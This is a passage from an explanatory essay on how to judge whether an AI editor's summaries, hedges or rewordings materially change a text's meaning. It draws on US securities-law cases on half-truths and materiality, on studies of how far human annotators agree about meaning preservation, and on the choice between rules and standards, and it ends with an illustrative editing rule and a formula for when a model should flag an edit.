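A company doesn't always have to disclose a material fact. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that this prohibition doesn't cover other omissions. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3 percent. In 2016, a United Nations body capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5 percent from 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent.

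An investor, Moab Partners, argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court held unanimously that breaking that regulation is not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must also identify a statement that the omission turned into a half-truth, meaning one that is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission, which is silence that carries no particular meaning, does not support such a claim.

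The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. In its other example, a seller tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property but not about a third that might cut through it. The buyer would reasonably assume that the seller had listed all the roads.

A summary is never silent in this sense, because it is offered as an account of the source. But what it implies about the facts it omits depends on what it covers. Each summary in the table leaves out the chest pain.

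| Summary of the drug-trial sentence | Does the omission mislead? |
|---|---|
| The trial included 40 patients. | Probably not, because the summary makes no claim about how the drug performed |
| Early results suggest the drug may lower relapse rates in some adults. | Probably, because readers will take this as the main outcome |
| The drug may lower relapse rates in some adults, and two of the 40 patients stopped treatment. | Yes, because the summary mentions that patients stopped but not the alarming reason |

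The third summary is a half-truth even though it keeps the most information. A checker that counted lost facts would rate it above the second. To find the fault, a checker has to start with what the summary asserts and then identify what a reader would need to know to understand those assertions correctly.

The second summary would be less troubling if the user had asked only for the benefits. A request can also make it wrong to leave something out. Another American law, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, makes companies liable if they omit required facts from the registration statement they file before selling shares. Likewise, if a user asks for the benefits and the side effects, a summary without the side effects is incomplete even if it misleads no one. The Court declined to say exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth, so harder cases such as the second summary have no official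 answer.

### Opinions, hedges and vague praise

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company's statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it also said that "literal accuracy is not enough", a point it repeated in *Macquarie*. Investors expect a company to have some basis for its opinions, so a statement of belief can mislead if, for example, the company never consulted a lawyer.

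An editor who shortens "We believe the drug is safe" to "The drug is safe" therefore turns the company's opinion into a statement of fact. If the drug is dangerous, the shortened sentence is false, while the original could still be an honest mistake. A model trying to write concisely is likely to cut "we believe" because it looks like padding.

Adding a hedge can mislead as well. In November 2003, Matrixx warned investors that lawsuits over its products could damage its business, but it didn't tell them that two people had already sued over their loss of smell. A model could do something similar by changing "two of the 40 patients stopped treatment because of chest pain" to "some patients may experience chest pain". The new wording presents something that happened as only a possibility, but a checker that looked only for exaggeration would approve it because it is more cautious.

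Courts also disregard "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Matrixx*, a government lawyer suggested that some of the company's statements might be puffery. The Court did not decide the question because Matrixx had not raised it, but "very strong momentum" is a likely example. The forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50 percent is much more specific, and an investor could use it to estimate the shares' value.

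By this standard, changing "early results" to "exciting early results" would probably be immaterial, though a cautious scientist could still object. Replacing a fact with praise is more serious. If a model changes "sales rose 2 percent" to "sales showed very strong momentum", the added words may be too vague to be material, but the reader has lost the figure that showed how weak the growth was.

### The 5 percent rule of thumb

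Accountants commonly treat an error of less than 5 percent as immaterial unless something egregious has happened, such as theft by senior managers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) explains why the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission do not accept this as a complete test. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission.

In its opening example, a company's errors together overstate its profit by 4 percent. The managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because none exceeds 5 percent. The staff had no objection to using the percentage as a first step, but it cannot replace an analysis of the circumstances. An error below 5 percent may still be material if, for example, it:

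- turns a loss into a profit
- hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- affects whether the company has complied with a loan agreement or a regulation
- increases the managers' pay
- conceals an illegal transaction

Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and costs of $100.4 million. Overstating the sales by half a percent, or $500,000, turns a loss of $400,000 into a profit of $100,000. A percentage can also make an error look more serious than it is. In a year when a company barely breaks even, a harmless error could exceed 5 percent of its profit but be a tiny fraction of its sales.

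A 5 percent limit on changed words would fail the same way as the similarity cutoffs described earlier. It would allow version 5 of the drug-trial sentence, which gives a false patient count but changes only one word in 24 (about 4 percent), and it would reject version 2, which is a faithful rewording.

The SEC staff noted in the bulletin that accountants tolerate larger errors in estimates than in items they can measure precisely. Similarly, changing "about 40 patients" to "roughly 40 patients" does no harm, but an exact count must stay the same. The staff also told companies to consider errors both separately and together. A model editing a text about a drug could soften a warning in one paragraph, make a benefit sound larger in another and drop a qualification in a third. A reviewer might forgive each change, but together they would give readers a much better opinion of the drug than the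 original would.

People can also exploit a known threshold by staying just below it. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes a complaint by Levitt, the SEC's chairman at the time, that companies deliberately recorded errors within a set percentage and then excused them as too small to matter. The SEC staff treat such intent as evidence of materiality, because managers would be unlikely to falsify a figure they thought investors would ignore.

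### How far experts agree on materiality

The SEC staff cite research with mixed findings on how auditors judge materiality. In a 1980 statement, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, considered two studies. One found that auditors did not judge materiality uniformly, and the other suggested that many used a threshold of 5 to 10 percent of net income. These findings could both be correct, since auditors using thresholds within that range can still disagree. If a company earns $100 million, an auditor with a 5 percent threshold and one with a 10 percent threshold will disagree about whether any error between $5 million and $10 million is material. Official guidelines for particular disclosures varied even more, from 1 to 10 percent.

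These studies are old and concern amounts of money, so they are weak evidence about whether people would agree that a change of wording matters. The court cases are more relevant, because judges had to consider what investors would infer from a text.

| Case | Trial court | Appeal court | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TSC* | Needs a trial | Material | Needs a trial (8–0) |
| *Basic* | Immaterial | Material because the company denied the talks | Both courts used the wrong test (6–0) |
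| *Matrixx* | Investors' allegations insufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient (9–0) |

In all three cases, the appeal court reversed the trial court, but the justices who took part were unanimous on materiality. The reversals don't show that judges usually disagree, because the Supreme Court tends to take cases that have divided lower courts. The lower-court judges were also applying different tests, which the Court then replaced with one.

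The shared test would not remove all disagreement either. In *TSC*, the Court held that a judge may declare an omission material without a trial only if it is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. In other cases, deciding what a reasonable shareholder would infer requires "delicate assessments" that the Court preferred to leave to a jury or trial judge.

### What an AI editor does not know

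Defamation law and securities law use similar words for materiality but apply them to different comparisons.

| | Altered quotations in defamation law | Company statements in securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A reasonable reader of the publication | A reasonable investor |
| Harm | Damage to the speaker's reputation | A poorly informed decision about shares |
| Baseline | What the speaker said | The facts, and the other information available to investors |

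The defamation baseline is closer to what an editor needs. If a company's draft already omits the chest pain, a model that corrects only the spelling has edited it faithfully, but the announcement may still mislead investors. Cutting a mention of the chest pain might not alter the total mix of information if newspapers have widely reported it, but the model would still have removed a warning that the company had chosen to include.

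The reason for the high threshold in *TSC* also applies less well to editing. The Court worried that companies would add trivial facts to documents that were already long. When a user asks for a spelling check, the facts are already in the text, so keeping them doesn't make it longer. The worry makes more sense for summaries, where every fact kept takes up space the user wanted to save.

The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that, because managers control what goes into a proxy statement, doubts about whether a fact is important should be resolved in favour of the shareholders the law protects. A model has similar control over an edit, and the user may not notice what the model removed. This supports keeping a fact when the model is unsure whether it matters.

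The most serious obstacle is that a chatbot may not know who will read the text. The shareholders in *TSC* had one proposal to vote on, so the judges could ask whether a fact bore on that vote. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten the drug-trial sentence may be writing for investors, patients or other researchers. A patient with a weak heart needs to know about the chest pain. An investor estimating sales also needs the words "some adults", because they limit how many people might buy the drug. A researcher planning a larger trial needs the number 40.

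Assuming a demanding reader only partly solves this, because readers demand different things. A reader with all of these people's needs would want almost the whole sentence, so the model could hardly shorten it.

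## How far do people agree that meaning has changed?

People usually agree on whether an answer matches a known fact, but they agree much less on whether a rewording keeps the meaning of its source. In one study of insurance contracts, law students agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. This disagreement matters for the automatic measures in earlier sections, because researchers test similarity scores and AI judges against human labels. It also matters for the legal tests, which depend on a court being able to work out how a reasonable reader would understand a text.

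### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly every edit is harmless. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 edits, each calls 90 of them harmless, and their labels match on 90. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would say "harmless" 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "changed" 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone therefore gives an agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the annotators closed:

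> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
>
> kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low kappa reflects real disagreement. Each annotator flagged ten edits, but only five were the same, so each considered half of the other's flagged edits harmless. If each had instead called 50 edits harmless, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 90 matching labels would give a kappa of 0.80.

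Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and a version called Fleiss' kappa handles more. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows any number of annotators, even if some skip items, and it starts from disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two labels either match or differ when the categories are plain. For a scale, alpha can use the squared distance between scores, so scores of 9 and 10 count as a disagreement of 1, while scores of 1 and 10 count as a disagreement of 81.

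### Five law students and an insurance contract

In Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" in an insurance policy could therefore extend a clause to bicycles, though most readers would treat the words as synonyms. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) give this example in *JUDGEBERT* to explain why they measured legal meaning separately from ordinary meaning.

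GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 difficult passages, each one to five sentences long, from Quebec home and car insurance forms. Five law students, all native French speakers, compared each simplification with its original. Before they started, the students practised on 15 other passages and received feedback. They could spend up to five minutes on each pair, but did not see the rest of the contract.

The students scored legal meaning from 1 to 10. They first chose a band, which was accurate (7 to 10), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1), then started at the top of that band and took off a point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or confusion. This procedure gives the first impression more weight than the errors. If a simplification omits the limit on a payout, a student who considers it otherwise accurate gives it 9, while one who thinks the omission makes it imprecise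 gives it 5.

| What the students judged | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Type of clause (18 categories) | 60% | 0.55 |
| Whether the new text was easier to read (4 options) | 57% | 0.18 |
| Preservation of legal meaning (10-point scale) | 26% | 0.10 |

Exact agreement is a strict test on a ten-point scale, since a 9 and a 10 count as a disagreement, but the students differed by more than that. Three usually gave similar scores and often awarded a 10, while the other two gave more 1s. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the students' legal knowledge led them to infer context and case law that the passages did not contain. They don't regard the spread as a fault, because lawyers interpret clauses differently. But a policyholder who relies on the simplified clause needs to know whether the insurer will pay.

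### A metric trained on the average

Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five scores for each passage and trained a small French language model, also called JUDGEBERT, to predict the average. If three students gave a passage 10 and two gave it 1, the model's target was 6.4, even though no student gave a score close to that.

On passages held back from training, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' averages. The next best metric, BERTScore, reached 0.46. Such a correlation is possible even when students rarely give the same score. If the strict students always scored five points below the lenient ones, the two groups would never give a passage the same score, but every student would rank the passages in the same order, and so would the average. The correlation therefore suggests that the model learned something about which simplifications these students preferred.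 It does not show which ones are acceptable, because a strict and a lenient student could rank them the same way and still set different pass marks.

A second version of the model reached a correlation of 0.97, but this figure is misleading because about two-thirds of the test consisted of easy pairs, in which the sentences were either identical or unrelated. The researchers had added 594 of these pairs to the data. On that test, BERTScore's correlation also rose from 0.46 to 0.94, and a general sentence-embedding model's rose from 0.13 to 0.92. The first version had never given identical sentences full marks, and the extra training did fix that.

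Neither version scored any of the original test passages above the students' average. Beauchemin and colleagues consider scoring too low the safer error, because bad simplifications would pass if the scores were too high. But the average is already higher than the strict students' ratings, so a score below it could still be too high by their standards. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may have fitted its small dataset too closely.

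### Checking facts and judging meaning

Annotators agree much more often when they have a verified answer to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the answers of 17 language models against established facts. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators working independently disagreed on only 29 of 300 general-knowledge answers.

Agreement figures are lower for judgements of rewording. In *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), people rated how well sentences kept their meaning after a model simplified them for translation. Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts*, asked three people to rate each rewritten definition of an academic term. In Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*,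 four language-technology researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their factual meaning.

| What people judged | Answers allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers against verified facts (*Halluscoring 2026*) | Categories | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| General-knowledge answers (Valjakka and colleagues) | Correct or not | Kappa 0.81 |
| Sentences simplified for translation (*Automatic Input Rewriting*) | 4-point scale | Kappa 0.45 |
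| Rewritten scientific claims (Wu and colleagues) | Same meaning or not | Kappa 0.25 |
| Rewritten definitions (Asthana and colleagues) | 5-point scale for meaning | Alpha about 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Simplified insurance clauses (*JUDGEBERT*) | 10-point scale | Alpha 0.10 |

These studies used different texts, people and scales, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the first two rows and the rest is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and it remains for the scientific claims even though people were asked a simple yes-or-no question.

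Asthana and colleagues also compared individual ratings with the majority's and got an alpha of 0.6 to 0.7. Some of that improvement is automatic, since each person's rating counts toward the majority.

Wu and colleagues argue that kappa understates how well their annotators agreed. On the 109 claims that two people checked, the labels matched 78.9 percent of the time, and 83 percent of all labels were "same meaning". Kappa puts chance agreement at 0.72. Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates, puts it at 0.28 and scores the same labels at 0.71. Both scores are correct, but they describe different things. The annotators agreed that most rewrites were harmless but disagreed about which ones were not, and a checker of edits has to identify those correctly.

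### Labels for doubtful cases

Some researchers have added categories for cases that are neither clearly faithful nor clearly wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an addition "benign" if the source does not support it but general knowledge or common sense does, so a reader would accept it. It calls a passage "questionable" if the label may depend on whom you ask. Everything else is either consistent with the source or "unwanted".

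Their 11 annotators, most of them experts, labelled 660 summaries. The researchers had chosen source texts whose summaries automatic checkers often disagreed on. Agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.68 when benign additions counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third option. Adding a middle category did not remove the disagreement, because annotators also disagreed about what belonged in it.

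In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) blame loose definitions for disagreement between annotators and replace them with a decision tree. A summary sentence is "out-dependent" if it follows from the source only with outside knowledge, and the annotator must cite a web page that supplies that knowledge. In one example, the source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament, which a reader can infer only by knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. A sentence is "ambiguous" if it has several readings that would get different labels. Among 2,044 summary sentences, about 9 percent were out-dependent and fewer than 1 percent were ambiguous.

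The two researchers who labelled the data reviewed each other's work, so their final labels are not an independent test of whether the tree raises agreement. But the tree does resolve some cases in *FaithBench*. One source mentioned an explosion at a factory in July 2013, and the summary called it the last one. Two of three annotators had labelled the summary's claim "questionable". Ding and colleagues label it out-dependent, because only outside sources can show whether there was a later explosion. In another case, all the annotators had rejected a sentence that is correct on one reading of the word "its", so they may all have overlooked that reading.

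### Which changes divide people

The scientific claims allow a rough comparison between kinds of change. Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite some claims to sound more cautious or to impress reviewers. In others, the model inserted a single hedging word or a single decorative word, such as "noteworthy".

| Rewrite | Judged to keep the meaning | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious tone | 78% | 67% | 0.09 |
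| More impressive to reviewers | 75% | 74% | 0.29 |
| One hedging word added | 85% | 85% | 0.25 |
| One decorative word added | 90% | 90% | 0.34 |

People disagreed most about hedged rewrites and least about decorative words. Each agreement figure comes from fewer than 30 claims, so the order of the middle rows could easily change. The researchers had also removed rewrites with a hedge next to a number or comparison, such as "approximately 20%", before sampling the hedged rewrites. Their guidelines would have made those cases easy to judge.

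People seem to disagree much less about clear factual errors. In *PerHalluEval* (2025), three annotators checked 4,000 Persian summaries and 4,000 answers to questions, all of which were supposed to contain false statements. A majority confirmed the error in more than 95 percent of each group, and agreement between annotators, measured by AC1, was about 0.9. Changing 40 patients to 400 or "lower" to "raise" should be similarly easy to recognise once someone compares the texts, though the study did not separate changed numbers from reversals. The study is also weak evidence about how well people find an error in a long document, since the annotators were looking at texts chosen because they contained one.

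Additions of similar length can differ widely in how many people accept them. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) discusses sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, in which the second sentence added a detail to the first. When the detail was "said the report", 97 people accepted that the second sentence followed from the first. Only 32 did when it was "American", and 7 when it was "all year round", in a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv. Acceptance seems to depend on how much the detail adds to the main point.

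Agreement about omissions is harder to assess, because Wu and colleagues tested no rewrites designed to remove a claim. The law students looked for omissions, but the researchers reported agreement only on the total score. Annotators would probably agree that version 4 of the drug-trial sentence leaves out the chest pain, though they might disagree about whether a short summary needed it.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) looked for features of texts that predict disagreement among people who classify them. People disagreed more about longer texts, but the number of hedges or negations made no significant difference. Hedges therefore do not necessarily make a text hard to label. The difficulty may arise only when someone has to decide whether adding or removing a hedge matters.

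These results weaken some of the evidence on AI judges. In Kaliutau's experiment, a single annotator chose the 80 changes, which all altered certainty, frequency or precision. Replacing "some" with "all" clearly changes the meaning, but other people might have accepted a few of the subtler changes that the judges were marked wrong for accepting.

### Disagreement that more people do not remove

Work on entailment suggests that people's disagreements about meaning don't come only from mistakes, so asking more people may not reveal a right answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes an earlier study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in which 50 people judged how strongly one text implied another. The disagreements were reproducible, so they did not come from random slips.

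A count of votes does not show why people disagree. They may read a sentence the same way but differ over how likely the conclusion is, or they may read it differently and each be certain. Readers of the drug-trial sentence, for example, could agree on what it means but differ over how probable it is that the drug caused the chest pain. Clarifying the wording would help if the sentence were ambiguous, but not if readers disagreed only about that probability.

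*X-PARADE* (2023) found the same difficulty when annotators compared paragraphs in different languages and marked each word as the same, new or inferable. Some annotators inferred details that others marked as new, and some marked obvious inferences as the same information. One accepted inference was from "the last decades of life" to "the end of the human life cycle". Annotators would disagree about whether an editor who made that change had added a small claim.

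### Why annotators disagree

Some annotators do careless work. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked freelancers whether summaries of short stories were faithful. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk approved 97 percent of the summaries, workers on Upwork approved 64 percent, and the researchers themselves approved 45 percent.

Annotators can also disagree because their instructions conflict. Wu and colleagues told undecided annotators to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version of a claim and not the other, which is close to Kaliutau's check for situations that a rewrite rules out. But Wu and colleagues also gave changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as an example of a rewrite that keeps the meaning. A method that won eight contests out of ten would arguably outperform its rival, but not consistently, so an annotator who followed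 the test would flag a change that the example allows. The four annotators flagged between 4.7 and 32.7 percent of the rewrites they saw, and a conflict like this could explain part of that range.

Other disagreements come from ambiguous wording. One of Ding and colleagues' summaries says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that systems should identify such ambiguities instead of just predicting how annotators will split.

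Finally, annotators may imagine different readers. Ding and colleagues point out that guidelines often refer to a generic reader without specifying what that person knows. A golf fan would understand the reference to the green jacket, but most other people wouldn't.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first two causes noise, because researchers can reduce them by correcting mistakes or improving the instructions. Disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience is signal, which researchers should record. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask the annotators. *ToxiREX* (2026) did this for a different task, annotating toxic comments. Annotators first chose identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at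 least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disputes were subjective, and the annotators usually recognised the other interpretation as valid.

### What raises agreement

Narrower questions appear to increase agreement most. Three Upwork workers who judged the story summaries sentence by sentence reached a kappa of 0.85. When Subbiah and colleagues judged whole summaries, their kappa was 0.27, and all three initially agreed on only 46 percent of them. Different people made the two sets of judgments, so the narrower question may not explain the whole difference.

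One explanation, from *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), is that people may approve a summary if most of it is right, even though one unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. To test this, the researchers had five AI models rate every sentence in four collections of summaries. They compared the human label for each summary with the average of its sentence ratings and with the lowest one. The average matched the human labels better than the lowest rating did for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

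They also looked at summaries that people had approved but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. One annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. An AI judge that correctly rejected such a summary would lose marks, because the benchmark's label is wrong.

Discussion also raises agreement. In *FaithBench*, alpha was as low as 0 in the first round, when annotators worked alone, and rose to between 0.58 and 0.75 after they compared notes. Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to hold their ground if they were confident, and report that even experts had missed errors the first time. But annotators who have talked are no longer independent, so the higher figures partly reflect persuasion, and two new readers can't be expected to agree as closely.

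The benefits of training and of marking the exact words are less clear. The law students had practice and feedback but reached agreement of only 0.10. Wu and colleagues highlighted every changed word, which doesn't show how much a change matters, and their annotators reached 0.25. Neither study included a group without this help, so agreement might have been lower without it.

A strict definition may do more to help people agree. *Out of Style* (2025), a study of reworded search questions, counts the meaning as preserved if both versions would get identical factual answers, and as changed if the rewrite alters an entity, a relationship or a limit on time or place. Two people could apply this definition quite consistently, but it barely covers tone or emphasis. Some of the agreement gained by asking a narrow question may come from leaving out the difficult part.

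High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. In one story, a man seems to win a woman's love, but then he kills her and cuts out her heart. The summary said he dreamed of finding love on Valentine's Day, and annotators who checked it sentence by sentence missed the error. Subbiah and colleagues found that different methods caught different genuine errors, and they combined the results of three.

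### Should the author have the last word?

In these studies, annotators judged texts that other people had written. The person who asks for an edit, however, often wrote the text and can settle some questions that no annotator can. For example, the writer of the factory sentence knows which event happened in 2007, and the writer of "may lower" knows whether "may" was a deliberate hedge or a habit.

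But what an author intends can differ from what readers take from the text. A researcher who is convinced that the drug works might approve "lowers", and readers would still get a stronger claim than the trial supports. The researcher is entitled to make that claim in their own name. Their approval means that the model hasn't deceived them, but it doesn't mean that the edit preserved the meaning.

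Authors also have less authority to say whether meaning has changed when a text involves somebody else. Masson was the person to ask what he had meant in the interviews, not Malcolm. An insurance policy binds the customer as well as the company that wrote it, so the company cannot decide alone that a simplified clause means the same as the original. Beauchemin and colleagues remark that the only complete test of legal meaning would be to argue the point in court.

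An author can also judge only the changes they notice and understand. Someone who has a letter translated into a language they can't read knows what they meant, but can't tell whether the translation means the same thing.

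## How should the rule be worded?

A developer could tell a model to "change only spelling and grammar" or not to "change the meaning materially". Legal theorists call the first a rule, like a speed limit, and the second a standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. An editing instruction needs both, because a developer can name a few harmful changes in advance, but whether other changes are harmful depends on what the text is for.

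### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anybody acts, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, because the drafters have to work through the cases in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because every judge and everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they require. People are also more likely to do what the lawmakers wanted if they can easily find out what that is.

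Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on how often someone applies it. Suppose a detailed editing rule costs $200,000 to draft, and judging an edit under a standard costs five cents more than checking it against the rule. The rule becomes cheaper after four million edits, and a popular chatbot would soon pass that number.

A rule that is easy to apply can still allow or forbid the wrong edits. "Change only spelling and grammar" is too strict for a user who wants a shorter letter. It is also too loose, because changing punctuation can change a claim. "The patients who had chest pain stopped treatment" refers to some of the patients. "The patients, who had chest pain, stopped treatment" implies that all of them had chest pain. Both sentences are grammatical, and a model that added the commas could describe its edit as punctuation.

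"Do not change the meaning materially" would forbid those commas and allow the shorter letter. But people would apply it inconsistently, since those who compared rewordings with their sources often agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Users can't predict what a model will do under this standard, and developers will find it hard to show that a particular edit broke it.

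Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard. A rule can be one line long or have hundreds of exceptions, so a developer who finds a rule too crude can add detail instead of switching to a standard.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) presents much the same choice, between clear rules and good judgement applied in context, and Anthropic leans towards judgement. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that models have to apply broad principles in new situations, though it grants that specific rules can make their actions more predictable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that an approach based on judgement should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. This advantage matters more for a text's tone than for a figure such as 40 patients, because ideas about what sounds polite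 or alarming change over time.

### Fixed prohibitions, and a standard for the rest

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults that apply unless somebody overrides them. An editing rule could also combine prohibitions with defaults, but users should be able to override both. The text is theirs, and they may want a number changed from 40 to 60.

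Numbers, names, negations and quoted words are the best candidates for fixed prohibitions. An editor seldom needs to change them to improve the style, changing them often does serious harm, and a program can find most of them. For example, a program can compare every figure in the source with those in the edit. That would catch version 5 of the drug-trial sentence, which measuring word overlap could not distinguish from a spelling correction. For quoted words, a fixed prohibition follows Justice White's view in *Masson* rather than the majority's.

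These prohibitions will block some harmless edits, such as changing "40" to "forty" or "did not accept" to "rejected", and some necessary ones, such as correcting a misspelt name. This does little harm, because the model can leave the wording alone and mention the problem. The prohibitions will also miss some changes in meaning. Version 6 replaces "lower" with "raise", which reverses the claim without adding or removing a "not". A longer list of forbidden words would catch more reversals, but never all of them, so a standard has to cover the rest.

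### What the line should depend on

The user's instruction sets the outer limit on what the system may change. Someone who asks for a spelling check has not agreed to new phrasing, however faithful it is, while someone who asks for a translation has agreed to have every word replaced but not to lose any claims.

Within that limit, the model has to consider how it presents the result, because each form makes a different promise to the reader.

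| Form | What it should keep |
|---|---|
| Quotation | The exact words, and enough context to show whose view they express |
| Paraphrase | Every claim, at its original strength |
| Summary | The main claims, and any fact without which they would mislead |

Whether a change is material depends on who is likely to read the text. A model can often tell this from the text; for example, a leaflet about side effects is obviously for patients. If the model can't tell, it can keep all the content when polishing, but it should ask who the reader is before summarizing, because a summary has to leave things out.

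The stakes should affect how sure the model must be before it makes a change without comment. Changing "may lower" to "lowers" alters the claim equally in a patient leaflet and in a school exercise, but the mistake does more damage in the leaflet. If a developer also used the stakes to define a material change, the model would count them twice.

### An illustrative rule

The following draft is an illustration. No developer uses it.

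> (1) Make only the kinds of change the user asked for. (2) Unless the user asks, do not change a number, a name, a negation or the words of a quotation, and do not present other words as a quotation. A summary may leave these out, subject to clause 3. (3) Make no other change that would lead the likely reader to a different conclusion about something that matters to them. Check how certain each claim is, whom it covers, what is new, and what a missing fact would lead the reader to assume. (4) If you are unsure whether a change breaks clause 3, keep the original wording. If the task requires the change, make it and tell the user. (5) Compare the finished text with the user's original and any changes the user has approved.

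The table applies the draft to the seven versions of the drug-trial sentence under two requests. The numbers in brackets refer to the clauses that forbid the edit.

| Version | Change | "Fix the spelling" | "Make this read better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "stoped" becomes "stopped" | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Faithful rewording | Forbidden (1) | Allowed |
| 3 | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | Forbidden (1) | Forbidden (3) |
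| 4 | Chest pain left out | Forbidden (1) | Forbidden (3) |
| 5 | 40 becomes 400 | Forbidden (1, 2) | Forbidden (2) |
| 6 | "lower" becomes "raise" | Forbidden (1) | Forbidden (3) |
| 7 | Endorsement invented | Forbidden (1) | Forbidden (2 if in quotation marks, otherwise 3) |

Clause 1 settles all seven cases for the spelling request, so nobody has to judge meaning. For the vaguer request, versions 3, 4 and 6 depend on the standard in clause 3, where judges are more likely to disagree. A developer could therefore help judges apply the rule more consistently by prompting users to make narrower requests, for example with separate buttons for spelling, style and length.

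Other requests change the results. The debating coach who asks for the opposite claim can have version 6. If someone wants a one-line summary, the model has to decide under clause 3 whether version 4 would be a half-truth. And if a report gives the number of patients as 40 on one page and 400 on another, clause 2 requires the model to leave both figures alone. A helpful model would also point out the discrepancy.

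### When to flag an edit

Clause 4 leaves open how unsure the model has to be. The answer follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that an edit changes the meaning materially, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the edit is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Staying silent is a mistake only if the edit is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. The model should flag the edit when flagging costs less:

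> (1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*
>
> *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*)
>
> *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. The model should then flag any edit with more than a one in ten chance of making a material change, even if the edit is probably harmless. The ratios in the next table are invented, but they show how much the cutoff could vary.

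| Text | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly email | 1 | 0.50 |
| Business report | 9 | 0.10 |
| Leaflet for patients | 99 | 0.01 |

The formula assumes that a flag always prevents the harm, but users ignore some warnings. If they notice only a fraction *r* of warnings, a flag prevents that share of the harm, and the cutoff becomes *F* ÷ (*F* + *r* × *M*). With *M* nine times *F* and half of warnings ignored, the cutoff rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Needless warnings probably lower *r* because people stop reading warnings, so a model that flags too much makes its useful flags less effective.

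The model also needs a reliable estimate of *p*. If 30 percent of the edits it rates at 0.05 turn out to be harmful, a cutoff of 0.1 will let all of them through.

### Responses between silence and refusal

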